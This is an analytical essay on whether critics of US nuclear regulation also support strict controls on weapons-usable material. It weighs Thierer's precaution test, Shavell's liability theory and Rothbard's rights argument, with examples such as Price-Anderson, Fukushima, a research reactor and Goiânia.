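Critics of the NRC write far more about radiation doses and construction costs than about bombs. Two of them, the technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer and the reactor developer Jack Devanney, accept some controls on nuclear technology and explain why. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, has commented in detail on security rules but said little about fissile material. Others mention weapons in passing or leave them out. Few critics, then, explicitly support both deregulating nuclear power and controlling weapons material, and most of the support that people attribute to them is tacit at best. Someone who omits plutonium from a paper on licensing may favour strict controls, oppose them or never have considered them.

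### Thierer and Devanney

Thierer is known for defending "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try new technologies without prior approval. In the R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he calls nuclear power the "ultimate example" of a technology that excessive precaution has regulated out of existence. But he makes exceptions for a few severe dangers. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he notes that governments have long restricted certain weapons, and says nuclear and chemical technologies need limits "to some degree even outside of militaristic applications" because misusing them could be gravely dangerous.

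Thierer gives a reason but doesn't say which controls it supports. He doesn't mention the Non-Proliferation Treaty, export licences, guards or limits on enrichment. "Nuclear technologies" also includes power stations, which a saboteur could misuse, so his sentence could justify some of the reactor regulation he criticises. To hold the two-part position, he would need to explain why the danger of misuse is so much greater for plutonium than for a reactor.

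In *A Desecrated Pledge*, an undated essay in his online newsletter, Devanney calls proliferation "the last bastion of the anti-nuke". Yet he concedes that a civilian programme can shorten the time a country needs to build a bomb, and that it can hide a weapons programme or provide a cover story for one. He also accepts that an enrichment plant can serve both civilian and weapons purposes. A power reactor could also make plutonium for weapons, although he says almost every nuclear-armed state found it easier to build special reactors for this.

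He therefore supports what he sees as the treaty's original bargain, in which countries give up the bomb and open all their nuclear sites to inspectors in return for full access to nuclear power. He thinks Iran was entitled to enrich uranium but broke the treaty by restricting inspections and linking enrichment to a weapons programme.

Devanney rejects most of the controls that exporting countries have added since. He describes the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common limits for nuclear exports, as an attempt to maintain a cartel. He sees no point in signing 123 agreements with the United States, and he encourages treaty members to buy or build enrichment plants and to recycle used fuel if they want to. He argues that no country should depend on a handful of possibly hostile suppliers for its electricity. He adds that such restrictions can backfire. The Carter administration's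 1977 threat to stop fuel shipments to countries that reprocessed gave those countries a strong incentive to become self-sufficient.

Whether the treaty grants a right to enrich is debatable. An essay for the Century Foundation points out that the text never mentions enrichment or reprocessing and calls for a stricter reading. Devanney cites William Foster, who led the American delegation and told the Senate in 1968 that enriching uranium, stockpiling fissionable material and developing plutonium-fuelled reactors would all be permissible under safeguards. This is good evidence of how the American government understood the treaty at the time, but weaker evidence that exporters must sell enrichment technology to anyone who asks. The treaty calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information, but it also forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others make weapons.

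A deeper problem is how inspection would work if many countries enriched uranium. Devanney believes that any country that wants a bomb can get one and that only force can stop it. If he is right, inspection would be useful mainly as a warning. That warning would come later if the country already had an enrichment plant, because enriching uranium to 5% takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%.

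Devanney accepts only part of the two-part position. He wants inspectors to watch weapons-usable material but would not restrict which treaty members may produce it. Under his rules, a country could separate tonnes of plutonium as long as the IAEA could count it. His essay is about governments, and he doesn't discuss the guards and accounting rules that protect material from theft inside the United States.

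President Carter, whose policy Devanney attacks, came closer to combining easier reactor licensing with strict controls on weapons material. In his 1977 statement on nuclear policy, Carter warned about the spread of technologies that give "direct access to plutonium, highly enriched uranium, or other weapons usable material". To limit that risk without giving up the benefits of nuclear power, he decided to defer commercial reprocessing indefinitely while the country continued to use conventional reactors. In 1978 his administration also sent Congress a bill to speed up reactor licensing, which did not pass. Carter wanted a much milder reform of licensing than Devanney does.

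### The Breakthrough Institute on security

In *Time to stop confusing nuclear weapons with nuclear power* (2017), Breakthrough's co-founder Ted Nordhaus argued that reactors and bombs differ in their physics, their technology and the institutions that manage them. He hoped that new reactors would succeed or fail on their merits "given proper public support and oversight", a phrase that doesn't specify what the oversight should cover.

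Nordhaus's comparison overstates the difference between weapons and reactors. He contrasts weapons that fuse atoms with power plants that harness radioactive decay, but reactors run on fission, and a modern thermonuclear weapon uses a fission explosion to start the fusion. The institutions overlap too, as the NRC's duties show. Anyone deciding how to regulate enrichment or reprocessing still has to deal with the material that reactors and bombs have in common.

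The Breakthrough Institute made its main demand for lighter security in a joint letter with the American Nuclear Society, written in 2021 or 2022, when Steve Nesbit was the society's president. According to the institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Persists with Higher than Necessary Hurdles*, Nesbit and Breakthrough's Rani Franovich objected to wording in Part 73, the rule on guarding plants and material. The NRC's draft security requirements for advanced reactors called for "high assurance of protection". Franovich and Nesbit wanted "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which they described as the NRC's legal mandate. They argued that the stricter phrase amounted to demanding zero risk and made advanced reactors harder to license without making anyone safer.

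Franovich and Nesbit also wanted the NRC to replace "high assurance" in the existing rule, which could have wider effects than their argument justifies. Part 73 uses the phrase both for power reactors and for sites with Category I quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but their published case is about reactors. They compare the risks of nuclear power with those of other energy sources and stress the need for clean electricity, neither of which helps decide how heavily to guard plutonium. Their summary of the NRC's security mandate mentions only public health and safety, leaving out "common defense and security", the part of the statute that most directly concerns bomb material.

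The effect would depend on how the NRC's staff interpret the two phrases. In 2016 the commissioners told them that "high assurance" and "reasonable assurance" call for the same level of regulation. If the staff follow that instruction, new wording would clear up some confusion without removing any guards. If they have been demanding more under "high assurance", as the letter implies, a blanket change could also weaken protection at Category I sites. The letter is weak evidence that Breakthrough wants that result, though it gives no sign that the institute wants to prevent it.

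In *Right-Sizing Nuclear Materials Security*, the Breakthrough Institute responds to the changes the NRC proposed to Part 37 under Executive Order 14300. It supports the aim of reducing the burden on licensees but asks the NRC to keep several protections. Part 37 mainly protects strong radioactive sources, such as the cobalt-60 that companies use to sterilise medical equipment. These sources cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but a thief could scatter one with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb".

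| Control | What Breakthrough wants |
|---|---|
| Repeat background investigations every ten years | Drop them, but add random sampling to the inspection programme |
| Detailed programme for maintaining and testing security equipment | Drop it where the equipment must still meet the same objectives, and explain what will count as proof that it works |
| Coordination and training with local police | Keep it annual, but let licensees use federal training to avoid duplication |
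| Backup communications | Keep the requirement in a simpler form |

Breakthrough bases its view of police training on how a theft or attack would unfold. Officers cannot become radiation experts during one, and firefighters, paramedics, hazardous-materials crews and federal teams would usually be involved too. Breakthrough therefore wants the NRC to plan for all of these responders, whereas the proposal would mainly make coordination with the police less frequent. Here a critic of reactor licensing is asking for more security than the NRC proposed. The comment shows that Breakthrough distinguishes paperwork from protection, but it concerns radioactive sources and does not show what Breakthrough thinks about plutonium, enrichment or export controls.

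### Proposals that leave out bomb material

*The Urgency of Rethinking U.S. Nuclear Energy Regulation*, Grant Dever's paper for the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity, a free-market think tank, repeats much of the case against LNT and ALARA. Dever mentions weapons production only when he discusses Canada's heavy-water reactors. They can run on natural uranium, so a country that uses them does not need enrichment plants, which he says reduces "potential misuse for weapons manufacturing". But operators can also refuel these reactors without shutting them down, which makes it easier to remove fuel early, while its plutonium is best suited to weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a heavy-water research reactor that Canada had supplied.

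Dever does not discuss the Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards or export controls, but some of his proposals could affect controls on bomb material. Ideally, he would have Congress create a Nuclear Innovation Agency with "exclusive jurisdiction over next-generation technologies" and a budget linked to the electricity those technologies produce. If the agency also regulated the HALEU that many of these designs need, it would have a financial interest in the industry's growth while deciding how well companies must guard the material. Congress could avoid this by leaving fuel security with the NRC, but Dever doesn't say whether it should.

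Robert Bradley, writing for the free-market American Institute for Economic Research, would go much further. In *Nuclear Power*, Bradley (2026) proposes ending the NRC's civilian programmes and repealing the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that limits the industry's liability for accidents. Private insurers would have to judge the risk of each plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which utilities set up after Three Mile Island to improve their own performance, would become the main overseer. Bradley also doubts that new reactors can compete without subsidies.

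Bradley would transfer the NRC's "military-related activities" to the Defense Department. The phrase could cover the two factories that make highly enriched fuel for Navy reactors under NRC licences, but it would not obviously cover a commercial HALEU plant or the few university reactors that still run on highly enriched uranium. Bradley also wants the Energy Department out of civilian nuclear policy, which, taken literally, would end its control over exports of nuclear know-how. His list of reforms does not name an agency to take over these duties. He may assume that one would, but he does not say whether he accepts or rejects strict controls on civilian bomb material.

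The remaining critics are even harder to place. Crawford noticed that Devanney's book leaves out proliferation but did not give his own view on the subject. Thierer cites J. Storrs Hall, who argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that regulation stopped the nuclear industry from learning through experience. Bradley quotes Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, who wants a new framework for nuclear energy based on free enterprise. These remarks concern licensing and subsidies, so they do not show where Hall or Heritage stands on weapons.

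Some writers whose main target is not the NRC are more explicit about weapons. In 2019 Joshua Goldstein, Staffan Qvist and Steven Pinker argued in the New York Times that nuclear power had not contributed to the spread of weapons, and credited international controls. A letter-writer in Physics Today's *Nuclear weapons vs. nuclear energy* supported nuclear power "with strong emphasis on safeguards and openness". In reply, Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues (2015) said governments should end the production, use and stockpiling of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Conventional reactors could keep running under such a ban because they need neither material.

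### Those who reject one half of the position

Michael Shellenberger founded the Breakthrough Institute with Nordhaus and later started another pro-nuclear group, Environmental Progress. In 2017, Nordhaus urged people to stop confusing nuclear power with weapons. A year later, Shellenberger wrote in Forbes that many governments value nuclear power partly because it gives them the option of building a bomb. He defended that motive, asking what right stronger countries had to deny weak ones the weapons they needed for self-defence.

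Jim Green, an anti-nuclear campaigner with Friends of the Earth Australia, describes what he saw as a striking reversal in *Nuclear lobbyist Michael Shellenberger learns to love the bomb* (2018). Supporters of nuclear power had spent years playing down its connection with weapons, he writes, and some were now openly acknowledging it. The nonproliferation specialists Gilinsky and Sokolski (2018) also accept the connection but see it as a reason to limit nuclear exports. People who agree that power programmes help countries get weapons can therefore disagree about policy because they disagree about whether the spread of weapons is dangerous.

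The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known argument that the spread of nuclear weapons might not be dangerous. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he started from the idea that leaders go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose. In a conventional war they can easily misjudge how much they will lose, but against a nuclear-armed opponent, even a small chance of losing a few cities outweighs almost anything they could win. A small arsenal is enough to deter them, because an attacker can never be sure of destroying every weapon first. Waltz concluded that nuclear weapons would make new owners and their rivals more cautious, and he preferred a gradual spread to a rapid one. In 2012 he applied the argument to Iran.

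Waltz's critics doubt that governments control their weapons as carefully as his theory requires. Scott Sagan, who debated him for years, argued that accidents and poor coordination can defeat a rational policy, and that military officers may favour attacking a rival before it can build an arsenal. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says the treaty system's basic premise is the opposite of Waltz's view, that each additional nuclear-armed country increases the risk that someone will use the weapons. No nuclear-armed states have fought an all-out war with each other, which fits Waltz's theory. But India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both had tested weapons. A few decades without nuclear war are also weak evidence about a disaster that might happen once a century.

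Even if Waltz is right, his argument supports relaxing only the treaties and export rules that stop governments from acquiring weapons. It doesn't justify relaxing the guards and accounting that stop thieves, because deterrence works poorly against a group with no cities to lose.

The Union of Concerned Scientists opposes lighter reactor rules and also wants strict controls on bomb material. In 2006 it opposed a Bush administration plan to separate "weapons-usable plutonium" from used American fuel. The physicists Gerald Marsh and George Stanford quote its appeal and call it "ill-conceived" in *Bombs, Reprocessing, and Reactor Grade Plutonium* (2006). Alan Kuperman, who directs a nonproliferation project at the University of Texas, raises concerns similar to the Union's in *U.S. Nuclear Energy Plans Could Proliferate Weapons*, where he criticizes White House support for what he calls "bomb-prone"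 fuel technology. These objections to particular fuels do not depend on how dangerous low doses of radiation are, so a reader could accept Devanney's criticism of LNT and still side with the Union of Concerned Scientists on reprocessing.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues that no one can reliably separate peaceful nuclear technology from military technology. It says that a country can use its fuel-making equipment for weapons, and that power reactors also make plutonium. If this is right, controlling material is not enough, and governments would have to restrict nuclear power itself.

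Cheaper reactors could also make weapons controls harder to maintain. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power, Energy Markets, and Proliferation*, Henry Sokolski argues that diplomats can more easily oppose a suspicious nuclear programme while nuclear power is uneconomic. If it became the cheapest clean energy, they would be less able and less willing to stop hostile states from building reactors as a step towards weapons. NRC reform would have a limited effect on this problem, because Russia and other exporters sell reactors regardless of American licensing rules. Reform might also help the United States enforce its controls. Devanney dismisses 123 agreements partly because American suppliers are no longer competitive, but cheaper American reactors would give other countries more reason to sign them.

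## Which harms justify asking permission in advance

The two-part position would let a utility build a reactor with little prior review and pay for any damage afterwards, but a company that wants two kilograms of plutonium would still need approval first. Its supporters have to explain why the rules differ. The reason may be that reactors and plutonium could do different kinds of harm. Thierer proposes a test based on how likely, sudden and severe the harm would be. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when the threat of a lawsuit makes people careful enough. The libertarian theorist Murray Rothbard argued that some weapons are illegitimate because nobody can use them without killing bystanders.

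### Thierer's five conditions

Thierer says in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that the case for precaution is stronger when harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". The table applies each condition to a reactor accident and to a stolen weapon.

| Condition | Core meltdown with a large release | Stolen weapon exploding in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | No, for any one plant | Probably not, though estimates vary enormously |
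| Tangible | Yes for evacuation and contaminated land, but most later cancers would be visible only in statistics, if at all | Yes |
| Immediate | Hours or days for the release, decades for cancers | Yes |
| Irreversible | Partly, since people can return to much of the land | Yes for the deaths, partly for the city |
| Catastrophic | Yes in cost, usually not in early deaths | Yes |

A terrorist nuclear explosion and a reactor accident differ most in how many people die at once. Charles Meade and Roger Molander of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2006 that a 10-kiloton bomb, exploded by terrorists in a shipping container at the Port of Long Beach, California, would kill about 60,000 people immediately or soon afterwards. They estimated that the early costs could exceed $1 trillion. Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident, killed about 30 people in its first few months.

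Neither harm is "highly probable". Devanney estimates one serious accident per 3,000 years of reactor operation, which gives a single reactor about a 0.03% chance of an accident in any year. Together, the 94 American reactors would have about a 70% chance of at least one over 40 years, so a regulator who considers the whole fleet might call an accident highly probable. But many of these accidents would release little radiation, as at Three Mile Island.

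Estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism are much further apart. In 2006 Matthew Bunn of Harvard published a model in which one set of illustrative inputs gave a 29% chance of an attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The political scientist John Mueller listed about twenty obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome. If the group had an even chance at each, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. Nobody has carried out such an attack in the two decades since Bunn's estimate, but his figure implies about a 50% chance of no attack over that period (0.71 × 0.71), so the lack of one doesn't show which estimate is closer.

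If precaution requires all five conditions, neither a reactor nor a bomb qualifies, so Thierer loses the exception he wants for weapons. His other writings suggest a looser test. His 2022 draft for the Technology Liberation Front joins the conditions with "or" and adds harm "directly threatening to life and limb". *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer 2014) accepts rare exceptions for extreme potential harms that directly threaten people physically, without requiring the harms to be likely. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* reports that he would accept precautions if regulators can show that a technology "could have" irreversible, immediate and catastrophic consequences.

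Thierer's examples also fit the looser test better. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) says precaution may be needed for pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. Such policing could do serious harm, but not the sudden mass killing that "catastrophic" suggests when the subject is a bomb, so he can't be requiring every condition in its strongest sense.

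But if any one condition is enough, the test covers too much. Ladders, cars and power stations of every kind threaten life and limb. A nuclear regulator could use that reading to defend most of the rules Thierer dislikes.

Thierer could instead mean that harm must be highly probable if governments impose no controls at all. In the 2022 draft, he defends limits on autonomous weapons because their "unrestricted use" would clearly be catastrophic. This reading makes sense of controls on plutonium, since guards are part of why the risk of theft is low today. But licensing is also part of why the risk of a meltdown is low, so a critic of the NRC would need to show that reactors would stay fairly safe with less of it. They might, since a meltdown destroys the owner's plant, whereas a thief who sells plutonium loses nothing when the buyer uses it.

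It seems most sensible to let a harm that strongly meets one condition fall short on another. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, controls costing $1 billion a year pay for themselves if they cut its annual chance by one in a thousand. No one would call a harm with that probability "highly probable". Regulators also need to consider what people lose when an activity is restricted. American reactors supply almost a fifth of the country's electricity, while very few people or companies have any use for separated plutonium. That difference supports the two-part position at least as much as the size of the harm does, but it isn't among Thierer's five conditions, though elsewhere he asks regulators to weigh costs against benefits. He also concedes, in a 2017 talk on the Technology Liberation Front blog, that there is no widely shared definition of technological harm.

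In the same talk, Thierer argues that policy should rest on evidence of concrete potential harm and not on "worst-case hypotheticals". This creates a problem for his view of weapons, because terrorists have never exploded a nuclear weapon in a city, so such an attack is a worst-case hypothetical. There is concrete evidence about what the weapon would do, but much less about whether anyone will obtain one. His exception for weapons therefore has to let officials act on severity alone when they can't estimate the probability well.

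Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, treats two of the conditions separately. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, he would have them pay for an "option", a way of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, he would take special precautions against the worst case. The power to shut down reactors works like Sunstein's option, since it lets regulators allow a new design and stop it if problems appear. Regulators have no similar option for knowledge of how to enrich uranium, because they can't make a government forget it once learned.

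However, always putting the prevention of catastrophe first would be too strict. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A government that followed such a rule might have to close every facility that handles highly enriched uranium, no matter how useful the facility or how small the risk of theft.

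Other writers reserve precaution for even larger disasters. Resilience's *Ruin is forever* describes a paper by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and others that uses nuclear power as one of its two test cases. According to *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, Read and his co-authors would let precaution settle a question only when harm could spread through a whole system and end in total ruin, such as extinction. That would exclude most reactor accidents, as well as a single bomb in a single city unless it started a wider war.

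### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Thierer generally prefers lawsuits and recalls after something goes wrong to permission in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that determine which works better:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm
- whether the victims would actually sue
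- how much each system costs to run

The ability to pay matters because people have little reason to prevent losses that will fall on someone else. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models a person or company whose assets, A, are smaller than the harm it might cause, H. If the chance of an accident is p, society is best served when the company minimises the cost of its precautions plus p × H. The company will instead minimise the cost of its precautions plus p × A, because it cannot lose more than it has.

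Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A device that costs $2 million a year would halve that chance.

Benefit to society: 0.00005 × $100 billion = $5 million a year

Benefit to a company with $16 billion to lose: 0.00005 × $16 billion = $0.8 million a year

The device is worth its price to society but not to the company. A company might still buy it to protect its own plant, which a serious accident could destroy.

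In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets how much reactor operators must be able to pay for accident damage. Owners of large plants must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all large reactors in the country owe up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident.

95 reactors × $158 million + $500 million ≈ $15.5 billion

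A surcharge for legal costs can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. Owners pay no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. The Act caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress promises to consider further compensation if damages exceed it.

Fukushima cost far more. In 2023 the Japanese government raised its estimate to ¥23.4 trillion, or about $156 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. About ¥8 trillion of this is for dismantling the damaged plant, which liability insurance would not cover. The remaining ¥15.4 trillion, about $103 billion, is for compensation, decontamination and storing contaminated soil. The American pool would cover roughly 15% of this second amount. In 2019 the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private think tank, estimated the full cost at ¥35 trillion to ¥81 trillion.

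If Devanney is right about low doses, a smaller and less costly evacuation and clean-up would have been enough, and the pool could cover the damage from more accidents. But a company can't count on officials to respond as he would, and the people they evacuate lose their homes and businesses whether or not the evacuation was necessary.

Victims of low doses would also struggle to win in court. Judges usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused an injury, so radiation would have to at least double a victim's usual risk of cancer. At the rate found in the INWORKS study of nuclear workers, doubling deaths from solid cancers would take nearly two grays. A neighbour's dose of one millisievert would be almost 2,000 times smaller. If LNT is right, a release could cause several deaths for which nobody could successfully sue.

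The case for lawsuits is stronger on knowledge and running costs. Operators know their own equipment better than the NRC does, although the NRC can learn from problems at every plant. Lawsuits cost little unless something goes wrong, while the NRC's budget is close to $1 billion a year. Shavell's conditions therefore support prior regulation of large reactors mainly because the worst accidents would cost more than owners can pay. They don't show how much regulation is enough or justify any particular rule about cables.

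A terrorist bomb fits his conditions much better. No one could pay $1 trillion, and the attackers might be dead or in hiding. Victims could perhaps sue a fuel company that had carelessly lost the material, but they would have to trace it first, and the company would go bankrupt after paying a tiny share of the damage. Intelligence agencies usually know more about thieves' plans than a fuel company does. Licensing also costs relatively little here, because only a few American companies and universities hold large amounts of highly enriched uranium.

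### Repealing the liability cap

Even with the reactor pool, the public would bear most of the cost of an accident on the scale of Fukushima. Robert Bradley, who wants to end the NRC's civilian programmes, blames the liability cap for much of the regulation that other critics attack. He says a 1957 government study estimated that an accident at a fairly small reactor could kill several thousand people and cause $7 billion of property damage, but insurers offered only $60 million of cover. Congress added up to $500 million of public money per accident and limited the industry's liability. Bradley says this put regulators in charge of safety instead of companies and their insurers.

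Bradley (2026), in *Nuclear at 70*, repeats his call for repeal. Owners would then have to cover uninsured damage with their own capital, so investors would have reason to examine reactor designs and judge the managers. Bradley would let the parties set radiation standards and have judges and juries decide disputes. This is more consistent than only cutting back the NRC, because he proposes something to replace it.

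Bradley expects $8 billion already collected in a nuclear fund to help pay for the change he proposes. But the industry's contributions under Price-Anderson have not built up such a reserve, because they are promises to pay after an accident.

Before the Fukushima accident, Japanese law already put no limit on what the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, would have to pay for damage. This did not make the company's managers careful enough to prevent the accident. The public still bore much of the risk, because the company could not afford the compensation and the government supported it financially, taking control in 2012. American owners often hold plants in separate subsidiaries, which could make it even harder for victims to reach the parent company's money.

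Critics of deregulation can therefore say that capped liability undercuts the case for light licensing. Replacing permission with punishment after harm works only if the punishment is large enough to deter. Cutting back licensing while keeping the cap would leave both safeguards weak. Repealing the cap would remove this inconsistency, but it wouldn't solve Shavell's problem, because bankruptcy also limits what a company pays.

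Defenders of Price-Anderson can reply that the Act makes more money available to victims than ordinary law would. If a chemical company or dam owner goes bankrupt, its competitors do not have to help compensate the victims. After a major reactor accident, operators also give up many of the defences available in an ordinary lawsuit. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the cap was worth less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, after people living near planned plants in the Carolinas challenged it.

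Higher compulsory insurance might meet both sides' concerns better than repeal. If owners had to cover $100 billion instead of $16 billion, insurers would have more reason to inspect plants, and the NRC could leave more decisions to the insurers. It's unclear whether insurers would sell that much cover at a price owners could afford. Shavell also thought liability and regulation could be useful together, since each can make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

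### Rothbard on weapons that cannot spare bystanders

Compensation may be the wrong standard for deliberate mass killing. Even someone rich enough to pay for a destroyed city would have no right to destroy it. In "War, Peace, and the State" (1963), Rothbard explains why in terms of rights, starting from a rule about violence between individuals:

1. No one may use or threaten violence against a person who has not attacked anyone.
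2. Self-defence is an exception only against the attacker. If someone robs you, you may fight the robber but may not fire into a crowd to stop him.
3. A rifle can be aimed at an attacker. The effects of a nuclear weapon spread over such a large area that they will kill innocent people too.
4. Using a nuclear weapon is therefore murder, and threatening to use one is also wrong.
5. Since no one can use these weapons rightly, "their very existence must be condemned", and everyone should give them up.

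The first two steps appeal even to many people who aren't libertarians. The third is usually true, but a small weapon used against a warship in mid-ocean might kill no bystanders. The fifth also needs more support, because an object with no legitimate use may still be harmless. Rothbard therefore has to assume that keeping a nuclear weapon amounts to threatening people with it. That is plausible for a government that keeps missiles ready to launch, but less so for a museum that keeps a complete weapon locked away.

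If the argument succeeds, it rules out the American arsenal as much as a terrorist's bomb. Rothbard would accept this result, since he wanted all governments to disarm. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty only obliges the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, so someone who defends the treaty as it works today cannot rely on his argument without explaining why those states may keep their weapons. They might say that the arsenals prevent war or that disarming too quickly would be dangerous, but then they are arguing from consequences rather than from an absolute right.

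A strict reading of rights might prohibit nuclear reactors as well, because the people living nearby didn't all consent to the risk of an accident. Rothbard could reply that exposing people to a small risk is not violence. In a 1982 essay on air pollution, he held that invisible emissions violate someone's property only if that person can prove they do harm. Under that standard, a reactor's routine emissions would be legal, because no neighbour could prove that a tiny dose caused a cancer. But the same standard could also allow emissions that do kill people, if no one can prove the cause.

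In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a risk of violating someone's rights must be for imposing that risk not to violate them. Forbidding every risk would rule out driving, while allowing every risk would let people play Russian roulette with strangers. Nozick found no principled way for a theory of natural rights to set a threshold between these extremes.

Nozick found no principle for setting a limit on risk, but the NRC has chosen a number. Under its 1986 safety goals, the risk of early death from a reactor accident, for an average person living near the plant, should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. That comes to about one in two million a year. It's reasonable to treat such a risk more like driving than like Russian roulette, but that judgement depends on the probability of harm and the benefits of electricity, neither of which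 can be derived from Rothbard's rule against violence.

Nozick also gives a reason to forbid some acts even if the victims would be compensated. If everyone knew that others could attack them and then pay compensation, people would live in fear, even those who were never attacked. This helps explain why compensation can't make private nuclear weapons acceptable. But the same reasoning might count against a safe reactor because it frightens people. Bradley quotes a description of nuclear power as "low risk, high-dread", and it would be odd if people gained a right to stop a reactor by overestimating its danger.

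Nozick's view of compensation better supports the two-part position. He argued that when a society forbids a risky activity for everyone's safety, it should compensate the people whom the ban disadvantages. A ban on private plutonium would not disadvantage most people. A ban on reactors would take away investors' opportunities and customers' electricity, so the people who wanted the ban would owe much more compensation.

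### Peaceful explosions, a research reactor and stolen caesium

From 1957 to 1977, the American government ran Project Plowshare, an attempt to use nuclear explosions for civilian work. In the 1962 Sedan test, engineers blasted a crater almost 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert, and wind carried fallout across several states. Planners also wanted to blast out a harbour in Alaska but abandoned the idea after local people and scientists objected. From 1967 to 1973, engineers set off nuclear devices deep underground in New Mexico and Colorado to release natural gas. The explosions did release gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no one wanted to buy it.

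A company that wanted to repeat the gas experiments would get fairly lenient treatment under all three principles. The likely damage would probably be far from catastrophic, so it would not meet Thierer's test for precaution. The people whose walls cracked would know whom to sue, and an ordinary insurer might cover the damage. If the landowner agreed and nobody lived close by, the explosion might not hurt any bystanders, which means Rothbard was wrong that no one can use such a device selectively.

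Yet the company would own something that works as a bomb. India described its 1974 nuclear test as a peaceful explosion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbade members without nuclear weapons to acquire any nuclear explosive device, whatever they meant to do with it. Nuclear-weapon states could carry out peaceful explosions for them but had to keep control of the devices. The treaty's rule depends on who possesses a device, while Thierer's test is easier to apply to what someone proposes to do with it. He could count every later misuse as part of the harm, but a regulator would then be judging possible future owners instead of the gas project.

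A research reactor's fuel can also pose a greater danger than an accident at the reactor. The University of Missouri uses uranium enriched to about 93% in a reactor that makes isotopes for treating cancer. The reactor produces 10 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 for a large power reactor, so its worst accident would be much smaller. But its core holds roughly 6 kg of uranium-235, so the fresh fuel for one core would exceed the 5-kg threshold for Category I. A thief would probably need several times that much for a simple bomb.

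Judged on accidents alone, this reactor deserves a much lighter licence than a power station. The risk of theft justifies a stricter one, because a power station's fresh fuel cannot make a bomb without further enrichment. Shavell's conditions lead to the same two conclusions, since the university and its insurers could probably pay for an accident but not for a nuclear attack. Rothbard's argument helps little, because the patients consent to treatment and the fuel is not a weapon. Weighing benefits against risks suggests that the university should follow its existing plan to keep making isotopes and switch to uranium that is harder to use in a bomb once suitable fuel is available.

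Radioactive sources in hospitals pose a more frequent but smaller danger. In 1987 two men looking for scrap metal took part of a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil. The part contained caesium-137, which glowed blue, and people shared it with friends and relatives without knowing what it was. Four people died, about 250 were contaminated, and authorities examined more than 100,000. A thief could use similar material in a dirty bomb.

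Loss or theft of radioactive material is the only danger here that comes close to being "highly probable". Governments report more than a hundred cases of lost, stolen or misused material to the IAEA in a typical year, though most do little or no harm. The caesium could not have killed as many people as a nuclear explosion, but it was dangerous enough to justify rules. Requiring a danger to meet all of Thierer's conditions before regulating it would leave this one to lawsuits, which did not help the clinic's neighbours in time. Shavell's approach would support licences, inspections and a deposit to ensure owners dispose of old machines properly.

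Rothbard's concern about selectivity again depends on how someone uses the material. A radiotherapist aims the beam at a tumour in a consenting patient, while caesium scattered in a street affects whoever is there. Banning radiotherapy because a criminal could misuse the source would make no sense, so Rothbard's argument supports punishing the criminal, but it provides no standard for how securely the hospital must store the source.

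### How far the kind of harm can justify the line

Thierer is right that speed and irreversibility matter. Trial and error is a good way to improve a technology only if people survive the errors and have time to correct them. Regulators can learn from a damaged reactor, and they can let companies test small reactors far from towns, but they can't sensibly wait for a terrorist attack to learn how well to guard plutonium. Thierer is wrong to also require that the harm be "highly probable", because that would prevent governments from acting against the rare disasters that most need prevention.

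Shavell better explains when lawsuits will fail, but his conditions do not separate all reactors from all weapons. On official figures, an accident like Fukushima costs about a tenth as much as RAND's hypothetical attack on Long Beach, and the responsible party could not pay for either. The owner of a reactor a few hundred times smaller than a large power station might be able to insure against the damage it could cause. Shavell's reasoning would therefore support much lighter licensing for small reactors, strict licensing for large ones unless their owners carry far more insurance, and prior permission for anyone who wants weapons-usable material.

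Rothbard points out that a nuclear weapon normally kills bystanders when it works, which a calculation of expected harm can miss. A reactor kills bystanders only when something goes wrong, and that difference is a good reason to treat a finished bomb differently from a power station. It does not settle what to do about uranium that can fuel a research reactor today and be used in a weapon later. To justify controlling that uranium, supporters of the two-part position need an argument about how hard it is to turn into a bomb and how well governments can keep track of it.

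## Controlling the material instead of the reactor

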